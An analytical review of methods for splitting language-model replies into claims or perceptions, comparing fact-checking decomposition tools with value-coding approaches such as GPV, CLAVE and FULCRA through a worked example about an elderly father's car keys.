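∃*e* [birth(*e*) ∧ of(*e*, the actor) ∧ in(*e*, Gongju) ∧ in(*e*, South Korea) ∧ in(*e*, 1967)]

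The formula reads "there is an event that is a birth, is the actor's, and took place in Gongju, in South Korea and in 1967". The finer list makes it easier to find which detail is wrong. But it also contains "He was born", which is true of everyone and so raises the score of any biography.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, also follow Russell and define an atomic claim as "an indivisible minimal fact". It must be impossible to split without losing meaning, true to the original, understandable without context, and verifiable. Verifiability has little to do with size. They class "Stephen Hawking is the greatest scientist in history" as an opinion, so it cannot be an atomic claim even though it is short and hard to divide.

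Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, doubt that atomicity is a useful goal. Their example is the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It splits easily into one claim for each state, but a reader could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Because they see no clear place to stop splitting, they leave atomicity out of their criteria for good claims.

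Value coders can stop splitting a statement when its parts would no longer express the value. A neo-Davidsonian list would split S2 into three claims: there should be a conversation, the father should take part in it, and it should happen before the user does anything with the keys. S2 expresses autonomy only through all three together.

### Claimify's four stages

Metropolitansky and Larson, of Microsoft Research, put their criteria into a method called Claimify. It takes a question and a model's answer and processes the answer in four stages.

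The first stage splits the answer into sentences with NLTK and attaches some surrounding text to each as context. In the second stage, Selection, a language model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The partnership between John and Jane illustrates the importance of collaboration". Only the existence of the partnership counts as verifiable, so the model removes the part about the importance of collaboration.

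The third stage, Disambiguation, looks for words or grammar that allow more than one reading. If the context settles the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to make it clear. If not, Claimify drops the entire sentence, including any parts that were clear. In one of Microsoft's examples, the United Nations found that contaminated water had made residents of a Libyan city ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Readers can't tell whether the UN or the writer drew that conclusion, so Claimify drops the finding about illness too. Depending on the language model, between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences were too ambiguous to keep.

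In the last stage, Decomposition, the model turns what remains into standalone claims. It uses square brackets to mark details it has inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets would also be useful for value coding, since a coder could see which words the extractor added.

### Testing what the claims cover

Metropolitansky and Larson measured coverage, or how much of a text ends up in the claims, by "elements", the separate pieces of information in a sentence. Their example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", has two verifiable elements, the number of stars and the number of stripes, and one unverifiable element, that the flag is iconic. One method might extract that the flag is iconic and has numerous stars and stripes, while another might extract that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. A test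 that only checked whether each method found something factual in the sentence would rate them equally. Under the element test, the second method makes no errors, but the first gets two misses for leaving out the numbers and one false alarm for including "iconic".

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the test on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which cover a wide range of questions. A language model identified the elements, classified them as verifiable or not, and checked whether each method's claims included them. When the two researchers reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

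The table shows results for four methods, all run with GPT-4o. One of them, DnD, splits sentences and adds missing context in a single prompt. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements. The middle column is the percentage of unverifiable elements that the claims stated explicitly, calculated as 100% minus the reported recall for those elements.

| Method | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements stated explicitly | Macro F1 |
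|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 11.2% | 83.7% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 80.5% | 56.2% |

Claimify is clearly the best of the four for checking facts. It covers about as many verifiable elements as SAFE while leaving out most of the unverifiable ones, and VeriScore misses a lot of factual content. For value coding, a method should cover the unverifiable elements too (the middle column), and SAFE and DnD, which have no verifiability filter, cover far more of them. They may still preserve values poorly, because not every unverifiable element expresses a value and a claim can include an element while distorting its point. But a method that leaves out nearly nine in ten unverifiable elements is very likely to lose values.

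Metropolitansky and Larson also tested Claimify without its Selection stage. Macro F1 fell to 54.4%, the largest drop from any of their changes, but 98.0% of the claims still followed from the source text, compared with 99.0% for the full method. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from including unverifiable content rather than from misstating the text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt the method, though the Decomposition prompt in this version still asks for factual claims.

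### What a verifiability filter removes

Factuality researchers have good reasons to filter. A search engine can't determine whether the user ought to talk to their father, and counting such advice as unsupported would unfairly lower the model's score. But models often express values through advice, requests, refusals, hedges and moral judgements. In the car-keys conversation, the model could have written any of the following:

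- "Taking a man's keys behind his back is wrong." (moral judgement)
- "I won't help you do this in secret." (refusal)
- "Could you ask him how he feels about driving at night?" (request)
- "I may be misjudging how much this would hurt him." (hedge)

A strict filter would probably remove all four. The published methods differ in how strict they are:

| Method | Content left out of the claims |
|---|---|
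| FActScore | Nothing by rule; the prompt asks for every fact in the sentence |
| SAFE | Claims that a model judges not worth checking |
| VeriScore | Advice, fiction and subjective opinions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every sentence classed as an opinion, an instruction or "other" |
| Claimify | Unverifiable sentences and parts of sentences, and sentences with unresolved ambiguity |
| TriQua | Unattributed opinions, value judgements, predictions, hypotheticals, advice, and statements about the reply or about what the model can't find |

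The amount lost also depends on the questions people ask. Zhang and colleagues sorted 2,907 sentences from Chinese answers based on web searches and classed 2,484 as facts, 258 as opinions and 64 as instructions. Their filter removes about 15% of sentences. Annotators found no factual claim in 37% of sentences in the Copilot answers. Replies to personal dilemmas could well lose more, since people who ask a chat assistant about a dilemma usually want advice.

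*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) has the most detailed rules. It has a language model write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with added details such as dates. In one example in the prompt, a user asks whether a city's new development plan will succeed, and the reply calls the plan a recipe for disaster and accuses the council of ignoring commuters. The prompt gives an empty list as the correct output for this example.

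Two of the rules deal with sentences that mix fact and opinion. Under the "buried fact" rule, the model keeps only the factual core, so it drops "innovative" from "The innovative Company X released Product Y". Under the rule for attributed stances, the model rewrites a reported opinion as a fact about who holds it. If a text says critics described a film as thrilling, the model extracts the fact that critics expressed a positive view.

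The second rule would make value coding depend on how advice is phrased. "Talk to him before you do anything with the keys" is advice, so TriQua's prompt excludes it. "Many doctors recommend talking to him before you do anything with the keys" reports what doctors recommend, so it stays. The two sentences give the user nearly the same guidance, but a model that attributes its advice to experts would appear to express more values than one that gives it directly. A coder who sees only the extracted claim also can't tell whether the model agrees with the doctors.

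Liu and colleagues tell the extracting model to keep words such as "can" and "may" in factual statements, so "Sedating medication may slow his reactions" would keep its hedge. Their prompt excludes sentences that begin with "I believe", so doubts that the replying model expresses in its own voice are more likely to be lost.

List items can also be ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a bullet such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company did. The line that introduces the list normally makes the meaning clear, but it may fall outside the few sentences given to the extractor. The filter could therefore keep some bullets in a long list of suggestions and drop others.

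### The claims in the car-keys reply

Without a filter, an extractor could turn the five sentences into eight claims:

| Source | Claim | Value code | After a strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Whether the user's father keeps driving is the father's decision. | autonomy | removed |
| S2 | The user should talk to their father before doing anything with his car keys. | autonomy | removed |
| S3 | Poor eyesight raises the risk of a car crash. | safety | kept |
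| S3 | Slow reactions raise the risk of a car crash. | safety | kept |
| S3 | Sedating medication raises the risk of a car crash. | safety | kept |
| S4 | A doctor can test whether the user's father is safe to drive. | safety | kept |
| S4 | An occupational therapist can test whether the user's father is safe to drive. | safety | kept |
| S5 | Most driving assessments take about an hour. | neither | kept |

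The filter removes S1 because it is a judgement about who should decide, and S2 because it is advice. S1 and S2 contained all the autonomy content, and the six remaining claims read like general information about medical fitness to drive. Someone who saw only those claims would conclude that the model had ignored the father's wishes, when it had put them first.

S1 is a borderline case. An extractor could treat it as a statement about the law, which would make it verifiable, so it would pass the filter. A fact-checker might then judge it false because a licensing authority can stop someone from driving. The sentence would be kept, but as a factual error rather than a statement of respect for the father.

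### Rules that have to change

The most important change is to remove the verifiability filter. The coder should decide whether a statement expresses a value, and can record "no value" for S5 as easily as for a sentence. If the extractor filters statements first, nobody sees what it discarded. Sentences with an unresolved ambiguity should also stay, with a note on the possible readings, because the ambiguity is often about whose value the sentence expresses.

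Advice, requests and refusals need a standard wording that keeps their force. "The user should talk to their father" works for S2, but "The user can talk to their father" would turn a recommendation into an option. The claim should also make clear whether the model is speaking for itself or reporting someone else's view. Claims drawn from mixed sentences have to keep words of praise and blame. For example, "his understandable wish to keep driving" expresses some support for the father, which is lost if "understandable" is dropped.

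The researcher should also settle the rule for splitting claims before counting them. A fact-checker has good reason to split S3 into three claims, because the one about medication could be false while the others are true. But the three causes of a crash arguably express a single concern for safety, so splitting by value would give one claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson check whether a claim is faithful to the source text by asking whether it must be true if the text is true. This works for S3 but not for S2, because an instruction such as "Talk to him" is neither true nor false. A better test for value coding is whether the claim expresses the same recommendation, refusal or judgment as the original sentence, just as strongly.

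## Extracting value-laden statements instead of factual claims

A researcher can extract value-laden statements directly instead of adapting a method designed for fact-checking. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). One language model reads a text and lists the author's perceptions, and another judges which values each perception supports or opposes.

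Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how much they agree with fixed statements. GPV takes similar statements, called perceptions, from what someone has already written, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. One example is "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities", which supports universalism and could appear in a questionnaire almost unchanged.

The term "perception" comes from a 1940s idea in psychology that people notice what matters to them. If a town plans a park, someone who values pleasure will talk about the recreation it offers, while someone who values economic efficiency will talk about the cost. What they mention is evidence of their values, even if neither names a value.

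### Four criteria for a perception

Ye and colleagues set four criteria:

1. A perception expresses a value and accurately describes the author.
2. It is atomic, meaning that it cannot be divided into smaller units of measurement.
3. It is self-contained, with enough context for a coder to judge it alone.
4. Together, the perceptions cover everything in the text that bears on the author's values.

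Fact-checkers also want atomic and self-contained claims. The main change is that the first criterion requires a claim to express a value, whereas fact-checkers require it to be verifiable. S1 and S2 therefore stay in, although a strict verifiability filter would remove both.

The requirement that a statement describe its author excludes values that belong to other people in the text. In one blog post, the words "friendly" and "goal" describe the boy or girl at the next desk, but a program that counts value words would attribute them to the blogger. The requirement is harder to apply to a model's reply, where the author is the model. "Your father values his independence" describes the father, and a coder has to decide whether the sentence expresses respect for his independence or only warns the user that he will object.

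### From a reply to a score

GPV has four steps:

1. A program cuts the text into chunks of 250 tokens, a little under 200 English words.
2. A language model, the parser, turns each chunk into a list of perceptions. Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.
3. A model called ValueLlama judges every perception against every value the researcher wants to measure.
4. The scores for each value are averaged over all the perceptions that received one.

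The parser's instructions contain the four criteria and one worked example, a blogger's account of the first day of a course that prepares people for religious vows. The correct output omits the date of the course and lists two perceptions: the blogger's happiness at seeing old classmates again and appreciation of a professor. A fact-checking method would probably have kept the date instead of the happiness.

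ValueLlama is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with extra training on labelled pairs of statements and values. Some of the pairs come from 44 psychological questionnaires and the rest from a collection that language models wrote and people checked. Given a perception and the name of a value, ValueLlama predicts whether the perception is relevant to the value. It also predicts whether the perception supports or opposes the value, with "either" as the answer when more context is needed. Because the prompt includes the name of the value, a researcher can use any list of values, including values absent from ValueLlama's training data.

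For a perception *s* and a value *v*, the score is:

*w*(*v*, *s*) = *p*(support | *v*, *s*) − *p*(oppose | *v*, *s*)

This applies only if the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the answer to the second question is "support" or "oppose". Otherwise the pair counts as unmeasured. If *M* is the set of perceptions with a score for *v*, the overall score is their mean:

*W*(*v*) = (1 / |*M*|) × Σ *w*(*v*, *s*), summed over every perception *s* in *M*.

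The car-keys reply fits in one chunk, and a parser might turn it into four perceptions. The table shows their scores for self-direction, the value on Schwartz's list closest to autonomy. The probabilities are invented.

| Source | Perception | Relevant | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Believes that the father should decide whether he keeps driving. | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
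| S2 | Believes that the user should talk to their father before doing anything with his car keys. | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| S3 | Is concerned that poor eyesight, slow reactions and sedating medication could cause a crash. | 0.10 | – | – | unmeasured |
| S4 | Favours a professional test of whether the father is safe to drive. | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | unmeasured |

S3 drops out because it is irrelevant to self-direction. S4 drops out because "either" is the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.55. The self-direction score is (0.94 + 0.76)/2 = 0.85. If the unmeasured perceptions had counted as zero, the score would have been 1.70/4 = 0.43.

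Leaving them out makes sense for a questionnaire, where an item about safety shouldn't lower someone's score for self-direction. But the score then doesn't depend on how much of a reply concerns a value. Ten more warnings about crashes would leave self-direction at 0.85. In the published results for 17 language models, achievement and benevolence had similar scores but very different frequencies. Every model scored between 0.87 and 0.97 for achievement and between 0.87 and 1.00 for benevolence, but 7,188 perceptions received a score for achievement and only 653 for benevolence. A researcher who wants to know how much of a reply serves each value has to count the perceptions, which GPV produces but does not report as a result.

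### How good the parser's lists are

Counting perceptions depends much more on the parser than averaging them does. Ye and colleagues checked the parser on 20 blog segments, from which GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted 88 perceptions. Four graduate students trained in psychology judged the results.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Expresses a value and accurately describes the author | 89.7% |
| Atomic | 95.7% |
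| Self-contained | 87.8% |
| Comprehensive | 93.8% |

The first three figures are the average percentages of perceptions that met each criterion. The last is the number of extracted perceptions divided by that number plus the number the annotator thought were missing. At 93.8%, annotators thought that about six of every 100 perceptions were missing on average.

These are good results for an old model, but the check is small and fairly lenient. The annotators judged an existing list without first writing their own, so the audit can't show whether two people would divide the same text into the same perceptions. Padding the list also raises the comprehensiveness score. If the parser had returned 176 perceptions and still missed six, its score would have risen to 96.7%, even if all the extra ones were worthless.

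It's also unclear how well the results from blogs apply to model replies. Bloggers write about their own feelings and choices, so it is usually obvious whose values a sentence expresses. A reply to someone who wants to take their father's car keys is about other people's choices, so coders have to infer the model's own values from its advice. The blogs also mostly covered everyday topics. Ye and colleagues note that the blogs rarely touched on controversial topics and that the annotators had similar backgrounds.

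A more basic worry is that a parser prompted to find values will find them even where there are none. The annotators rejected about one perception in ten as not value-laden or not true of the author. S3 shows how this could happen. It lists three medical risks, and the parser added the words "is concerned that" in the table. Most readers would probably accept the addition, because there is little other reason to mention crashes in this conversation. S5 is a harder case, because a parser could turn "Most assessments take about an hour" into "Wants the user to see that an assessment is manageable", which sounds plausible but would assign a value to a sentence that has none.

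The instructions do little to prevent this. Their only example contains perceptions, and nothing in them indicates that the list may be empty. Liu and colleagues' factuality prompt, by contrast, includes a text for which an empty list is correct. An easy test would be to run the parser on bus timetables or assembly instructions and count the perceptions it returns. A newer model would probably follow the four criteria more closely than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it could also invent more plausible perceptions.

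### How good the scores are

Ye and colleagues held back 50 values and 200 questionnaire items from ValueLlama's training to test it. ValueLlama was right about relevance in 90.0% of cases and about support or opposition in 91.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model from 2023, reached 79.8% and 87.5%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "support" would score 73%, since 146 of the 200 items support their value. No item was neutral, so the test doesn't show how well ValueLlama uses the answer "either", which decides whether a relevant perception counts. Questionnaire items are also easier to judge than most perceptions, because psychologists write each one to express a particular value.

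Ye and colleagues then applied the whole method to 17 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, a small Llama 2 model, six versions of Qwen and two of Mistral 7B. GPT-4o wrote questions designed to bring out each value. In one, the model has to say whether it would follow its own path if it disagreed with its team's plan. Replies to such questions contain choices and reasons in the first person, so they are more like blogs than ordinary advice.

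The replies produced 19,910 measured pairs, each linking a perception to one of Schwartz's ten values. In 86.8% of them, the perception pointed in the same direction as the model's overall score for that value. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the measurements are stable. Agreement ranged from 58% for tradition to 97% for benevolence. Achievement had 96% agreement and accounted for more than a third of all pairs.

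Some agreement is guaranteed because the overall score is an average of the same perceptions. According to the published counts, someone who ignored which model wrote a reply and guessed the most common direction for each value, such as "support" for achievement and "oppose" for conformity, would be right for 17,226 pairs, or 86.5%. Using each model's own score gets 17,279 right, or 86.8%. Almost all of the agreement therefore comes from directions that the 17 models share.

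I would not read much into the 86.8% for the choice of unit in any case.

 A parser that split every perception in two would leave the percentage almost unchanged, since both halves would usually point the same way.

Other results are better evidence that GPV measures something real. Across the 17 models, scores for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to rise together and those for opposing values tended to move apart, as the theory predicts. When the models answered questionnaires directly, scores for almost all values rose together, probably because some models agree with everything. GPV's scores also predicted which of two models was safer in 85.6% of cases, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires. The 85.6% comes from the best of several value lists, and GPV reached 73% with Schwartz's values alone.

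Ye and colleagues acknowledge that even the fit with Schwartz's circle could also be explained by ValueLlama having learned in training how values relate to one another. A coder that already associates self-direction with opposition to conformity could produce the expected pattern from badly divided text. They did not also code the same replies by sentence or as wholes. Researchers first made that comparison in 2026.

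### Two lists from one reply

The four perceptions in the table above are not the only reasonable reading of the car-keys reply. Another parser could return five:

| Source | Perception | Value code |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | Believes that the father should decide about his driving, and that the user should talk to him before doing anything with the keys. | autonomy |
| S3 | Is concerned that poor eyesight could cause a crash. | safety |
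| S3 | Is concerned that slow reactions could cause a crash. | safety |
| S3 | Is concerned that sedating medication could cause a crash. | safety |
| S4 | Favours a professional test of whether the father is safe to drive. | safety |

The list of four has two perceptions for autonomy and two for safety, while the list of five has one for autonomy and four for safety. Both lists cover everything except S5.

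The criteria can justify either list. S2 alone could be about kindness, and merging it with S1 makes clear that it concerns the father's right to decide. The requirement for self-contained perceptions therefore favours merging them. Someone who stresses atomicity would object that deciding and being consulted are different things. The same person should probably split S3 too, unless the three risks count as one concern. The criterion "cannot be divided further" doesn't settle which list is right until the researcher specifies what is being divided.

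GPV's own scores would barely differ between the two lists, because both lists support autonomy and safety throughout and both values would score close to 1. This is a strength of averaging, but it also means that GPV's good results are little evidence that its perceptions are suitable for counting.

### Building a list of values from perceptions

GPV needs a list of values to measure. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses perceptions to produce that list. It adapts an old method from psychology, in which researchers collect words for values from dictionaries, ask people to rate themselves on each, and look for words whose ratings rise and fall together. The new version replaces the dictionary with text written by language models.

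The parser first extracts perceptions from this text, and a model called Kaleido names the values behind them. A program removes near-duplicates and keeps whichever name occurs more often. GPV then measures the remaining values in 693 "subjects", made up of 33 language models that each ran with 21 prompts meant to push them towards particular values. Finally, principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of measurements that vary together, sorts the values into five factors:

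- Social responsibility, including equity, empathy and teamwork
- Risk-taking, including boldness and adventure
- Rule-following, including order, responsibility and prudence
- Self-competence, including confidence and achievement
- Rationality, including objectivity and logic

Ye and colleagues argue that these factors suit language models better than Schwartz's values, which describe people. The factors predicted which of two models was safer in 87% of cases, compared with 74% for Schwartz's ten values and 81% for his four broader groups. These averages vary a lot with the choice of test models, so the lead over the four groups is weak evidence for their argument.

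The statistical fit is mixed too. On one common index, where 1 is a perfect fit, the five factors scored 0.68 and Schwartz's systems scored 0.56 and 0.23, all below the 0.9 that researchers usually look for. On another index, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse than both. The comparison also favours the five factors, because the individual values came from that system's own list and software had to assign them to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

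More encouragingly, the order of the five factors within a model stayed similar when the prompts changed. Scores from questions about values and scores from attempts to provoke harmful replies had an average correlation of 0.87. But Ye and colleagues did not audit the parser again. They rely on the 2024 check of 88 perceptions from blogs, although all the text they now parse comes from language models. Any values the parser adds could end up in both the list of values and the scores.

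### Value concepts in CLAVE

Two methods from Microsoft Research Asia code the whole reply. One of them, *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024), also starts by having a large language model restate what matters in a reply, but it gives these restatements to a second model as hints and doesn't code them.

CLAVE's large model extracts "value concepts" from replies. Each concept must explain the judgement about a value, apply to a whole class of similar cases and involve only one characteristic. For example, a reply on how to break into a house and one on how to keep a hostage share few words, but both yield the concept "Providing steps to commit illegal activities". CLAVE builds a pool of these concepts from replies that people have labelled. It then extracts concepts from each new reply and matches them to the closest ones in the pool. A smaller model takes the reply, the definition of one value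 and the matching concepts, and classifies the reply as adhering to the value, opposing it or unrelated to it.

One concept for self-direction, "advocating for personal choice in life-affecting decisions", fits S1 well, but it would fit a reply about a patient who refuses surgery equally well. A concept can leave out the father and his driving because the smaller model is also given the reply, whereas a perception is supposed to include them because a coder has to judge it without the reply.

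This generality makes the labels more robust. On replies labelled for Schwartz's values, Mistral 7B, a small model, was right 76.3% of the time without concepts and 75.3% with them. On altered versions of the replies, some reworded and some edited so that the correct label changed, it scored 70.9% without concepts and 75.1% with them. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) uses CLAVE to identify values in open-ended replies for the same reason.

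However, the concepts would make poor units to count, because CLAVE is designed to remove repetition, and calculating a share requires counting repeats. The three risks in S3 would probably all match one concept about warning people of danger, and a second paragraph of warnings would match the same concept.

### One label per value in FULCRA

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) labels each reply directly, without restating it first, on 58 specific value items from Schwartz's work. The label is +1 if the reply aligns with the item, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. The paper then converts these labels into one for each of the ten basic values. The first version of the dataset had 5,000 replies, and the version that Yao and colleagues published in 2024 has 20,000.

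For the first version, GPT-4 labelled every reply five times with different prompts, and the most common label was used. When the five labels agreed too little, three people with master's degrees in psychology decided. This is a sensible way to reduce the influence of any single prompt, and GPV has no equivalent for its parser. It would be harder to combine five parser runs by vote, because the lists could differ in length as well as content.

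Scoring whole replies is still common. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) asks models questions that set two of Schwartz's values against each other and has a language model score each response on two dimensions.

FULCRA would probably give the car-keys reply +1 for self-direction, +1 for security and 0 for most other values. If the reply also contained the sentence about the father's hidden eye test, it would both support and oppose his autonomy, but FULCRA could still give self-direction only one label. With GPV, the new sentence would add a perception with a negative score. If that score were −0.80, the average for self-direction would fall from 0.85 to 0.30, and a reader could trace the drop to that sentence.

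## How much decomposition methods differ in granularity and completeness

Two extractors can produce lists of very different lengths from the same reply. The car-keys reply became eight claims under one set of rules and four or five perceptions under another, and none of those lists is plainly wrong. The gap is often wider on real texts, especially those that give advice.

### Seven ways to divide the same biographies

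Researchers had done little to test the extraction step before Wanner and colleagues compared seven methods in 2024. They reused 6,000 biographies published by Min and colleagues, in which twelve language models each described 500 people. Every method divided the same text, so any difference in the results had to come from the method.

Six of the seven methods prompt a language model with an instruction and worked examples. One of these takes its examples from WiCE, a dataset of claims in Wikipedia, and another adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The seventh, PredPatt, uses rules to extract claims from the sentence's grammar and uses a language model only to make them fluent.

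| Method | Claims per biography | Claims the source sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| FActScore examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
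| Russell's definition with neo-Davidsonian events | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |

The extractor PredPatt introduces errors that can change how models rank. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. GPT-4 ranks first among the twelve models under the other six methods but third under PredPatt, so anyone who relied on PredPatt would have blamed GPT-4 for the extractor's errors.

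The other six methods differ less in their scores than in their claim counts. The finest returns more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, yet both give an average FActScore of 33.0%. Four of the six, including the finest, rank the twelve models in the same order. The score can stay this stable because finer splitting increases supported and unsupported claims at a similar rate. A value's share would be equally stable only if sentences about autonomy split as readily as sentences about safety, and the car-keys reply suggests that they don't.

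How finely the worked examples were split affected the number of claims far more than the instruction did. Two prompts with the same examples and different instructions returned 32.6 and 32.9 claims, and cutting the fixed examples from seven to one added only 1.3. But when Wanner and colleagues divided the same example sentences more finely, the count rose to 43.5. Researchers coding values should probably spend less time wording the instruction to "split into the smallest units" and more time deciding how to split the examples.

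### Why a longer list can score better

The third column of the table is a measure that Wanner and colleagues call DecompScore. It checks claims as FActScore does, but against the sentence they came from instead of an outside source. If *Y* is a set of texts and *A*(*y*) is the list of claims from text *y*, then:

DecompScore is the average number of claims per text that are supported by their source sentence: DecompScore = (1 / |*Y*|) × Σ Σ 1[the source sentence supports *a*], summed over every claim *a* in *A*(*y*) and every text *y* in *Y*.

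Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest DecompScore, which is their own (42.3). They reason that a list covering the whole text in small pieces will contain more supported claims than one that leaves things out or combines them.

A list of claims can also grow without covering anything new. An extractor gets one supported claim from S3 if it leaves the sentence whole and three if it separates the causes of a crash. It could then add "Crashes are a risk" and "Eyesight can be poor", which S3 also supports, and reword all five claims for a total of ten. It would score 10 even if it skipped the other four sentences, while an extractor that returned one good claim for each sentence would score 5.

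Huang (2025) similarly objects in *DecMetrics* that a model can score very highly by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claims. Wanner and colleagues read some of the lists and found that many claims from the FActScore prompt repeated an earlier claim and added one detail. They recommend combining DecompScore with this kind of manual check, and acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal score for a text without a reference list.

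### Measuring how much a claim contains

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of individual claims. They define atomicity as:

atomicity = log₂(number of atomic facts in the claim)

A higher atomicity value means a less atomic claim, which makes the name confusing. A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2, so each step doubles the number of facts. Lu and colleagues use −1 for claims that are partly trivial, such as the claim that a book exists. If the WiCE prompt and the neo-Davidsonian prompt preserved the same information without overlap, the WiCE claims would be larger by log₂(43.5/20.2) = 1.1 steps on this scale.

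Lu and colleagues tested which claim size suits the verifier, the model that judges whether a claim is true. They started with single facts that people had extracted from biographies and repeatedly merged claims in pairs, until some contained sixteen facts. They gave the claims to three small language models and measured each model's confidence, defined as the difference between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false".

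The verifiers' confidence peaked at different claim sizes. With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, and an older 7B Llama model about claims with two facts. The third model, T5-3B, was most confident at four facts, but its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all sizes, so I wouldn't treat four as its best size.

They then trained a small program to decide, for each claim, whether to split it again, and rewarded it when the verifier became more confident. On claims from Perplexity AI, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 (on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with fixed prompts. On claims from ChatGPT, the verifier's confidence also rose, but accuracy was lower than with the FActScore prompt in five of six comparisons.

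Value coders may also work best with units of a certain size, but this result suggests that choosing the size at which a coder seems most confident is risky. Comparing the codes with those of careful human readers would be safer. The researcher also has to decide what the formula counts. For S3, counting facts gives an atomicity of log₂ 3 = 1.58, and counting concerns gives log₂ 1 = 0.

### Scoring completeness, correctness and repetition

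Atomicity describes the size of a claim and says nothing about whether the list as a whole is any good. *DecMetrics* has three scores for this, all of which rely on a model that estimates whether one text supports another:

- Completeness = the probability that the merged claims support the original text.
- Correctness = claims that the original text supports ÷ all claims.
- Semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*), summed over every group *C* of overlapping claims, where *P*(*C*) is the proportion of claims in the group.

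Two claims belong to the same group if either supports the other. The three claims from S3 about eyesight, reactions and medication form three groups, so their semantic entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Three wordings of the eyesight claim would form one group and have an entropy of 0.

An extractor can easily score well on one measure while doing badly on another. One that returns the original text as a single claim gets high completeness and correctness but zero entropy. The small model Llama 3.2 3B had by far the highest entropy in Huang's tests, 2.62, but the original texts supported only 10.8% of its claims. The largest of Huang's own extractors scored 93.7% for completeness and 99.0% for correctness, with an entropy of 0.28. Low entropy is expected in this test because the texts contain only about 1.5 atomic claims on average.

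The grouping rule can put distinct claims in the same group. Suppose the extractor adds "Some conditions raise the risk of a crash" to the three claims from S3. All three support the new claim, so a program that applied the rule literally would put all four in one group. The entropy would drop from 1.10 to 0, although only the new claim is redundant.

It's also doubtful whether the scores would work on advice. Huang trained the judging model on examples built from 180 Wikipedia summaries. It was right 99.1% of the time on new examples of the same kind, but only 83.3% and 72.0% on two general test sets where existing models reach about 94%. Even with an accurate judging model, dropping a word of praise or blame might barely change the estimated completeness, though the loss could matter for coding values.

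### Medical advice is harder to divide than biographies

The best evidence on advice comes from Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*. They collected 300 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit, then used a language model to rewrite the answers in the style of a chatbot, with explanations and expressions of empathy. They compared FActScore and VeriScore with their own method, MedScore, which prompts the extractor to keep conditions and turn instructions into statements.

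| Method | Claims per reply | Replies with no claims | True according to GPT-4o | Supported by medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 70.5% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 81.9% | 65.2% |

The longest lists of claims are more than seven times the length of the shortest, compared with about twice the length for the biographies. The scores also vary much more. GPT-4o rates the same replies as mostly false when FActScore divides them and mostly true when VeriScore does. Part of the gap comes from VeriScore's verifiability filter, which no method in the biography test had, but FActScore's claims were also poor.

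Huang and colleagues report that MedScore extracts up to three times as many valid facts as earlier methods. This figure comes from only three replies. Two annotators checked the extracted claims by hand and accepted 28 of MedScore's 39, 14 of FActScore's 75 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. It is believable that MedScore extracts more valid facts, but three replies are far too few to establish how many times more.

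The definition of "valid" also doesn't suit value coding, because a claim is invalid if a medical source couldn't confirm it. This rules out sympathetic remarks such as "Your pain can be very tiring". The annotators rejected 21 of FActScore's claims as unverifiable, some of which a value coder might well keep. Their other objections are more relevant to value coding. They found that 18 claims were redundant, 17 had lost a condition or qualifier, and 7 contained something the reply never said (a claim could have several faults).

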